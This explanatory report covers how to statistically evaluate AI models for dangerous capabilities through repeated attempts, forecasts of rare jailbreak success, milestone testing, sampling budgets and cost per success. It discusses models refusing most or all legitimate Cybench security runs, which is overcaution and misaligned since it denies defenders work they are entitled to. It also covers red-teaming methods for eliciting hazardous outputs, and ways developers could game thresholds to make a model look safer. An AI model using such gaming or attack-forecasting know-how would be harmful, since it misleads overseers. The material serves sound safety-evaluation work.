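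They also tested the beta distribution using the results expected from 64 attempts per problem. It underestimated pass@1,000 by about 1 to 4 percentage points on three of the four sets. On the fourth, primary-school mathematics, it predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved, when the true share was about 0.2%. These errors are small in percentage points, but the estimates used twice as many attempts per task as the developers' largest count.

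Even 10,000 attempts leave some doubt about pass@1,000. The 70B model never solved 87 of the 140 programming problems. If its success rate on those 87 is exactly zero, its pass@1,000 across all 140 is 28.7%. If the rates are slightly above zero, as a standard statistical adjustment assumes, it is about 32%.

### Forecasting across many prompts

As well as repeating a task under the same conditions, attackers can reword a request thousands of times, and a rare wording may work much better than the ones an evaluator tried. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic, presents a way to predict how well the most effective wording would work.

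The researchers take 100 to 1,000 test prompts and estimate each prompt's probability p of producing the harmful output. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the ten highest and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000 tries. The line then predicts that the best of 10,000 prompts would work about once in 180 tries, and the best of 100,000 about once in 50.

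Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each, using requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 90,000 prompts. The forecast for the most effective prompt was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

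In most of these tests, the harmful output was one specific sentence, because the researchers could calculate its probability without sampling. They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and checked each one for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applied a similar approach to 7,725 queries. The researchers estimated the risk of each query in a 30% sample and used those estimates to forecast the highest risk among the rest.

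Both studies assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, but a real attacker can adapt after each failure. For models trained to refuse, the forecasts mainly measure how often refusals fail, so they are more useful for testing a released model's safeguards than for ruling out an ability.

### Testing a long task in stages

On a long task, an evaluator can learn more by testing each step separately. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this milestone method for hazard evaluations in 2024. They divided a task into steps that the agent had to complete in order, started the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each step, and ran it several times. Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives an estimate of the success rate on the whole task.

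Suppose a task has three steps, each with a 10% success rate. The agent completes the whole task once in 1,000 attempts on average, so there is about a 90% chance that 100 full runs would all fail. If the evaluator runs each step 100 times, each should succeed about ten times, which is enough for a rough estimate of its success rate.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested milestone-based estimates on ten multi-step tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, using 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs of each milestone. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval on just one task. When only the final answer had to be right, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated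 success because it doesn't count runs where the agent skips a milestone, changes the order or finds another route. The researchers chose tasks whose steps depended on each other, so the error could be larger on more open-ended work.

Phuong and colleagues had a second method for steps on which the agent always failed. A human expert looks through a list of the agent's possible next actions, starting with the most likely, and picks the first useful one. If the expert picks the i-th action, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). This halves the estimate even when the first action is good, so an agent that needed no help on a 20-step task would appear to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were always too low and bore little relation to the true rates.

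Milestones are more useful for finding out where an agent fails. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, the intermediate results showed that Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely got far enough to have any earlier findings to reuse. An evaluator who looked only at the final score could have concluded that the model was unable to reuse information, even though the test had barely measured that ability.

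### What forty failures can rule out

Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini 1.0 models on a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Both models failed all ten runs at every milestone. The researchers reported a 97.5% upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a single full run would succeed.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, October 2026) examines what can be inferred from such a record about a campaign of many attempts. At 97.5% confidence, the forty failures are consistent with a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone. Of all the combinations of rates consistent with the record, this one gives a full run its highest chance of success, about one in 16,600. The risk from a whole campaign depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure.

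If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, finishing the task takes four successes in a row. A campaign of B attempted steps, where each step is one try at one milestone, has B − 3 places where such a streak could start. The chance of finishing is therefore at most

(B − 3) × 0.088^4,

which stays below 1% up to 169 steps. This formula slightly overstates the risk, and a computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185 steps.

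If the attacker keeps every milestone already passed, any four successes in the campaign are enough to finish. The record then supports a 1% limit on the chance of finishing only for campaigns of up to 10 steps. At a success rate of 8.8% per step, this attacker would have a more than 99.9% chance of finishing within 169 steps.

Many real attacks fall in between. An intruder who has stolen a password can usually reuse it after a later step fails, until the defenders notice and change it, and an agent writing software can save its files. An evaluator who assumes that each failure erases all progress may therefore greatly understate the risk.

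Both limits also depend on assumptions that the forty runs did not test. The agent must have no other route and no way to skip a milestone. Its chance of passing a milestone must not exceed the rate measured from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. An agent could break this condition by learning from its failures or by reaching a milestone in a better position than the evaluator prepared. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that such problems are common. Without further evidence for these assumptions, a record of failed milestones is too weak to rule out an ability.

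### Attempts that fail together

Most of these calculations treat attempts as independent, but a badly worded prompt, a broken tool or an overloaded server can make a whole batch fail. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) warns that uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic when responses are correlated.

Suppose one prompt in ten lets a model succeed on half its attempts, and the other nine never work. The average success rate is 5%. An evaluator who picks one prompt at random and runs it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing only failures, and would then report an upper limit of 3%. If the attempts were independent, a 5% success rate would produce 100 failures only 0.6% of the time. An attacker who tried ten randomly chosen prompts ten times each would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The evaluator would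 have learned much more by spreading the same 100 runs over many prompts.

On multi-step tasks, a shared cause can also make success more likely than the product of the steps' separate success rates. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of an agent that either succeeds at every step of a campaign or fails at every step. If it succeeds in 10% of campaigns, separate tests of two steps would each show a 10% success rate. Multiplying them gives 1%, but the real chance of completing both is 10%. If the steps may be related in this way, the forty failures show only that a full run can't succeed more often than its hardest milestone. The upper limit on a single run's chance of success then rises from one in 16,600 to 8.8%.

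When attempts share notes, memory or a lasting set-up, they aren't independent, but evaluators can treat the whole campaign as a single trial. If 299 independent campaigns all fail, the chance that a campaign succeeds is at most 1% with 95% confidence, however closely related the attempts within each campaign are. Running that many campaigns is expensive, but the result also covers attackers who learn from their failures, if the test campaigns allow the same learning.

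### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator who can afford only a limited number of runs could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim before testing, including the model version, the limits on each attempt, the value of k and the highest acceptable chance of success. Check whether the budget could support the claim even if every run failed.
2. Run every task the same number of times, with at least 16 attempts if possible. Spread the attempts over several prompts and sessions.
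3. Spend the rest of the budget on tasks with no successes, or very few. If there are too many, start with those most similar to tasks on which the model has succeeded. Analyse these runs separately, because the first results determined which tasks received them.
4. Calculate pass@k directly where k is no larger than the number of attempts per task. Beyond that, calculate the range of values consistent with the results before fitting a curve.
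5. On long tasks, use milestones to find out where the agent stops, but keep some full runs to check whether it has found another route.
6. If the upper limit is still above the acceptable level, record the ability as unresolved and run a fine-tuning test or treat the model as having it.

Suppose a developer has 40 hacking tasks and $40,000, enough for 4,000 runs at $10 each. It runs each task 20 times, and the model solves eight of them at least once. It then runs the other 32 tasks another 100 times each, and every run fails. If the attempts are independent, the success rate on any one of the 32 is at most 3%, and their average pass@100 is at most 9%. With 100 attempts at each, the model would solve fewer than three of them on average. That may be enough to show that the model is below a threshold for broad hacking ability. If solving any one of the 32 would cross the threshold, the result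 is inconclusive, because pass@100 on a single task could still be as high as 95%.

The published results should include the number of attempts and successes for each task, because an average hides the tasks with rare successes. Singh and Singh recommend keeping direct measurements, ranges and forecasts separate, and stating how well a forecasting method has predicted held-out results. The developer should also say how many different prompts and sessions it used, whether attempts could learn from each other, and how much progress it assumed an attacker would keep after a failure.

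## Writing the sampling budget into a threshold

An evaluator can't work out how many failed runs are enough without knowing how many attempts an attacker could make. Few capability thresholds specify that number, and evaluators following a policy of matching realistic attackers have to work it out themselves. Once a developer has described an attacker, the number is the attacker's budget divided by the cost of an attempt, or lower if time, detection or a lockout would end the attack sooner.

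### From a budget to a number of attempts

Suppose an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 2% of the time, so a success costs $2,500 on average. An attacker with $10,000 can make 200 attempts and has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. If the target locks after three attempts, the attacker can spend only $150 of that budget, and the chance falls to 6%.

The general rule is

k = min(B / c, mT / t, L),

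where B is the budget, c is the cost of an attempt, m is the number of copies of the model the attacker can run at once, T is the time available, t is the time an attempt takes, and L is the number of attempts the target allows. Time is often the easiest limit to escape. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to solve the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range, so one copy could make 46 such attempts in 30 days, but five copies could make 230.

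An attacker who can spend only the average cost of a success may still fail. In the example, $2,500 pays for 50 attempts, which give a 64% chance of at least one success. A 90% chance takes 114 attempts, or $5,700.

The cost of an attempt includes the cost of checking its result. If each check takes someone an hour, at $100 an hour, $10,000 buys only 66 attempts and a 74% chance of success. One-off costs, such as building a copy of the target, are subtracted from the budget first. Someone who downloads or steals a model also has to pay for the computers that run it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this makes stolen and open weights less valuable as models rely more on inference compute, the computing they use while working on a task.

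Detection can leave most of a budget unspent, even though it doesn't set a fixed limit. If defenders notice 5% of failed attempts and the attacker has to stop when they do, the chance of success falls from 98% to 29%, and the attacker spends about $725 on average before succeeding or getting caught.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's search for unknown flaws in the OpenBSD operating system, in which about a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. An attacker who wanted a flaw that serious should therefore have expected to pay for the whole campaign. The campaign also produced several dozen other findings, so an attacker satisfied with any of them would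 have paid a few hundred dollars for each. The runs weren't strictly repeated attempts, because the researchers pointed each one at a different file.

### Cost per success

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) divide the cost of an attempt by the success rate to get the cost per success for several models and a human expert, who they assume is nearly always right. They then take the lowest figure among the available options. On AIME 2024 problems, a correct answer cost $14.67 on average when the choice was between GPT-4o mini and an expert, and $2.03 when it was between o3-mini and an expert. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest cost for hard mathematics problems roughly halved every few months.

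When a test produces no successes, evaluators should report a lower limit on the cost per success rather than an infinite cost, because the true success rate may be above zero. After 100 failed attempts at $50 each, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3%, which means only that a success costs at least about $1,700 on average.

The measure also doesn't show how much money an attacker needs to start. An attempt that costs $2,500 and always works has the same cost per success as one that costs $50 and works 2% of the time. Someone with $1,000 can't afford the expensive attempt, but could make 20 of the cheap ones and have a 33% chance of at least one success. Someone who gets only one try at a target would much prefer the expensive attempt.

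### Hacking agents compared by cost

*Beyond Success Rate* measures how hacking agents perform at different levels of spending. The researchers ran each agent three times on each of the 39 Cybench challenges. In most cases, they capped spending on the model at $2.10 per run.

They then applied a limit of $0.80 to the finished runs, counting a run as a failure if its recorded spending passed that amount. This cost nothing beyond the original runs. The agents couldn't see their budgets, so a real limit of $0.80 would probably have produced similar results.

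| Model | Success with $0.80 | Success with $2.10 | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

A test with the lower limit would have understated Opus 4.8 much more than GPT-5.5, which solved most challenges using little of its budget. Most models had solved nearly all the challenges they would solve within about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving challenges after 800.

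The paper gives a cost per solved challenge of $1.16 for GPT-5.5, $1.45 for DeepSeek v4 Flash and $3.18 for Opus 4.8 (in a later run). These figures seem to divide the cost of all three runs by the average number of challenges solved in one, since Opus 4.8's total of $94.58 is more than 39 runs could cost under a $2.10 limit. If so, one successful run cost about a third as much, or $0.39, $0.48 and $1.06 respectively.

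For DeepSeek v4 Flash, the same calculation gives $0.34 per successful run under the $0.80 limit. The higher limit added 12 successes at about $1.54 each. An attacker with many possible targets would do better to give up at $0.80 and move on, while one who needs a particular target might pay for the longer run. The replay can't show whether a fresh attempt would have worked as well, because it varies the spending within an attempt, not the number of attempts.

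Cost per success can be misleading when a model refuses most of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost of any model, $0.42 per solved challenge, but a success rate of only 9.4%. It refused 106 of its 117 runs and solved the challenge in the other 11. The refusals cost almost nothing, so they barely raised the average. In later runs, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, its success rate was 87.2%, although other things may also have changed by then. A threshold based on cost needs a helpful-only model as much as one based on pass@k does.

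### Four threshold designs

A developer could write a sampling budget into a threshold as a fixed number of attempts, a fixed amount of money or tokens, a maximum cost per success, or a curve of success against spending. Each gives the developer different ways to make a model look safer than it is.

| Threshold | What keeps a model below it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed k | Rare success, whatever an attempt costs | Allow few tokens or steps in each attempt |
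| Fixed budget | Rare success or expensive attempts | Use wasteful software, assume high prices, or divide the budget badly between attempts |
| Maximum cost per success | Expensive successes | Add tasks the model almost never solves, or let hopeless runs continue |
| Curve of success against spending | Low success at every level of spending tested | Stop testing just before the curve rises |

A fixed k is the simplest option to apply and compare, but it ignores the price of each attempt. Two models that each succeed on 1% of attempts have the same pass@10, even if an attempt costs $1 with one and $1,000 with the other. With $10,000, an attacker could try the cheaper model 10,000 times and almost certainly succeed, but could try the other only ten times, with about a 10% chance of success.

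A fixed budget is closer to the attacker's situation, and METR (2026) describes a score at fixed spending as the typical way it reports most evaluations. But the evaluator has to decide how to divide the budget among attempts. The AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each got a tenth of the tokens. The table gives averages for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

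| Benchmark | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |

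At these totals, ten attempts did better on average. With smaller totals, one long attempt did better, and on SWE-Bench Pro ten attempts became better only at 23 to 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, the three newest scored slightly lower with ten attempts than with one, though that test had only 12 problems. A threshold with a fixed budget should therefore use whichever division gives the highest score, because an attacker could choose it.

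A maximum cost per success makes different kinds of attack easy to compare, but averaging across tasks can hide a cheap success. Suppose a model solves one task in ten for $5 and spends $500 failing at each of the others. The average cost per success is $4,505, even though the solved task cost only $5. Evaluators should calculate the cost for each task before averaging.

A curve of success against budget gives the most information, and a developer can turn it into a threshold by requiring the chance of success to stay below a chosen level up to a chosen budget. A second limit at a smaller budget can cover attackers with little money. McFadyen and colleagues similarly note that results at high compute show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at low compute bear on misuse by actors with fewer resources. Replaying long runs gives the part of the curve at smaller budgets without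 new runs, as it did for the hacking agents.

### Many attackers, falling prices and long releases

Limiting each campaign's chance of success can still allow a lot of total harm if many people attack. Suppose 500 people each run an independent campaign with a 1% chance of success. On average five of them succeed, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. A developer who wants at most a 5% chance of any success among the 500 would need to limit each campaign's chance to about 0.01%, and no affordable number of test runs could establish that a model meets that limit.

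Cost per success can help to estimate the total number of successful attacks. If attackers together spend $250,000 on attacks that cost $2,500 per success, they will succeed about 100 times, provided the model works equally well on all their targets and they keep trying after a success. Estimating the total from a success rate at a fixed k or a fixed budget requires a separate estimate of the number of attackers.

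As the cost of running a model falls, an attacker can afford more attempts with the same budget. Suppose a model succeeds on average once in 2,000 attempts, and $10,000 buys 200 attempts when the developer publishes its weights. An attacker who spends that much has about a 10% chance of at least one success. If the cost of running the model halves every year, the same money buys 1,600 attempts after three years, and the chance rises to 55%.

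A test at a fixed k would give the same result throughout those three years. A dollar budget accounts for cheaper attempts, but only if someone repeats the calculation. A curve measured in tokens is easier to update, because the developer can convert it to dollars at the new price without running the model again, as long as the original tests used at least as many tokens as the budget now buys. AISI also warns that cheaper tokens will make high budgets available to more people.

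The developer of a closed model can retest it, limit access or withdraw it. Attackers can keep a published model's weights for years, so its developer has to allow for future sampling prices before release. If the developer expects prices to halve each year and people may use the model for three years, that could mean multiplying today's k by eight. Attackers may have switched to a better model by then, but the developer can't count on that when claiming that its own model lacks an ability.

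### Inference compute in policy

Governments have mostly used the amount of training computation to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that none of the thresholds he surveyed attaches an obligation to inference.

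Ord explains why this matters with the rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute might then perform almost like one trained with 10^27. He says the main limitation is that many methods stop helping well before that point, though developers are finding ways to use more inference compute.

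Ord also sees a problem with adding inference to the legal threshold. Current rules are meant to identify dangerous models, but the new threshold would also depend on how someone used the model. Capability thresholds can partly avoid this problem by specifying the attacker. For example, a model could cross the threshold if it gives a person with $10,000 a greater than 10% chance of success. That test is still about the model, even though the result changes with prices and software.

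Proposals for safety testing are closer to what such a threshold needs. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report results over a range of inference compute, and that they justify how they allocate it and what feedback they give the model. Cerruti argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that a model that seems safe in a limited test may become unsafe when attackers spend more, adapt their methods and buy as many attempts as the reward justifies.

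A company that runs its own model can also reduce k directly. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing inference and finds that commercial technology already supports 15 of them, including usage metering and rate limits. But users can spread requests over many accounts, and he considers none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs the model itself. A developer should lower k because of a rate limit only after testing whether attackers can get around it. If it publishes the weights, it should assume there is no limit.

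### Objections to large budgets

Almost any model would eventually pass almost any test with unlimited attempts, so evaluators should have a reason for their choice of k. This is less of a concern when the budget is limited. For example, someone guessing a six-digit code has only a 0.02% chance of success in 200 attempts. Evaluators can also give the same budget to an older model they already consider safe. If it passes too, the task may be too easy, or the verifier may be accepting lucky results.

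A larger budget doesn't always lead to more success either. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a much larger simulated budget barely improved its success rate. In *Beyond Success Rate*, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget for investigating security incidents changed its score by only 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. But AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on attacks against two simulated networks and found that performance rose with the logarithm of inference compute, with no plateau. The budget could decide the result of a network attack evaluation, so the developer should set it before seeing any scores.

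False alarms are a more serious concern. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a model is below this limit, the evaluator requires 2,844 failures in a row. A model with a 1% chance of success in 100 attempts would still succeed at least once in 2,844 attempts about 25% of the time, and so fail the test. Allowing one success and increasing the number of attempts to about 4,500 keeps the same confidence and reduces the false alarm rate to about 8%.

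Unnecessary safeguards can also stop useful work. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench runs, and refusals affected 5 of its 93 runs at investigating security incidents, a task for defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher after account verification, which suggests that controlled access can return some abilities to legitimate users. A developer could therefore respond to a rare success with a fine-tuning test and limits on unverified users, and keep the strictest measures for abilities that attackers can use cheaply or reliably. Large sampling budgets would be hard to justify if every success were treated as a reason to block everyone.

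Evaluators also have limited time and money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs are soaring and that some testers get far less time with models before release. Ruling out an ability by sampling costs much more than attempting the attack. If every run fails and each attempt costs both sides the same, the evaluator must spend about 28 times the attacker's budget to show that the attacker has at most a 10% chance of success, and about 300 times to show at most a 1% chance.

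A developer can afford that for an attacker with $1,000, but an attacker with $1 million would require $28 million of testing. Developers can save money by starting with cheaper tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence in which developers first compare a new model with earlier ones, then test for particular missing skills, and simulate a whole attack only if those tests don't settle the question. AISI is working on ways to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs. A developer that still can't settle the question shouldn't switch to an attacker with a smaller budget just because the testing is cheaper.

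### What the model adds

A model may also succeed at a task without enabling an attacker to do anything they couldn't already do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. It cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of steps.

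The comparison has to give both sides the same budget. If an attacker could hire an expert for $2,000 to do what a model does for $2,500, the model may add little. Erol and colleagues' human baseline is useful here, but they assume that a qualified expert is available. An attacker may not find one who is willing to help, and asking could expose the attacker. One expert also can't work on a thousand targets at once. The model could therefore add a lot even when its cost per success is higher.

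Comparisons with earlier models also need equal spending. The research group Epoch AI notes that the rise in software flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview may partly reflect a sharp rise in spending on the search. Anthropic's programme for defenders included up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found some of the same flaws with that much money. If an earlier model would have succeeded as often on the same budget, the new one adds little capability at that task. But if the earlier model was already dangerous, the comparison doesn't show that the new one is safe.

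### When a single attempt is the better measure

The budget rule already gives k = 1 when a target allows only one try. Single attempts also matter when nobody will choose among the results, as in ordinary research work or when a model might cause harm on its own during a routine task.

Single-attempt success also matters for misuse by large numbers of casual users, most of whom would try once and give up. If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, about 200 of 10,000 people who each try once will succeed. With a model that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, about ten will, even though a patient attacker might eventually get the result from either model. A developer could set one limit on pass@1 for casual users and another on the success rate at a larger sampling budget for determined attackers.

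### A sample statement

The example below concerns software that an attacker can copy and attack in private, where the case for pass@k is strongest. It assumes that each attempt costs $10, the average AISI paid for its long hacking runs, so an attacker with $1,000 can make 100 attempts. The developer chooses 40 test programs so that a working exploit for any one of them would be serious.

Making 113 attempts at each program takes 4,520 attempts in total and costs about $45,000. If no more than one succeeds, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the average pass@100 on these programs is at most 10%. The calculation assumes independent attempts, and it doesn't limit the risk for any one program to 10%. A model that solved one program every time would fail the test, although its average pass@100 would be only 2.5%. Failing that model is reasonable here because one exploit would be serious.

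The threshold needs to specify the verifier in as much detail as the sampling budget. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers within an attempt on Humanity's Last Exam. Doing so raised scores by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they weren't. An attacker with a private copy of the target program would see whether an exploit worked, so the agent being evaluated should see it too.

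How long the result remains valid depends on the price of an attempt. If it falls to $5, the attacker can make 200 attempts, and the same results support an upper limit of 19% on the attacker's chance of success. Evaluating the risk from an attacker with $100,000 would require a different approach from the start, because this design would then cost about $4.5 million.

> The developer will treat the model as having crossed this threshold unless tests show, with 95% confidence, that an attacker with $1,000 has on average at most a 10% chance of producing a working exploit for a program in the test set. The tests will use a helpful-only version made from the same snapshot as the release candidate, and the base model too if the developer will publish it. At $10 per attempt, the attacker's budget buys 100 attempts. Each attempt starts afresh and may use up to 50 million tokens and 1,000 tool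 calls. An attempt succeeds if the exploit retrieves a secret file from a clean copy of the program, and the agent can check this as often as it likes within the attempt. For each version tested, the developer will make 113 attempts at each of 40 programs, spread over at least ten prompts. If more than one attempt succeeds for any version, the developer will apply the stronger safeguards until further tests show the model is below the limit. It will review the result every six months, or sooner if the cost of an attempt falls below $8 or better agent software becomes available.
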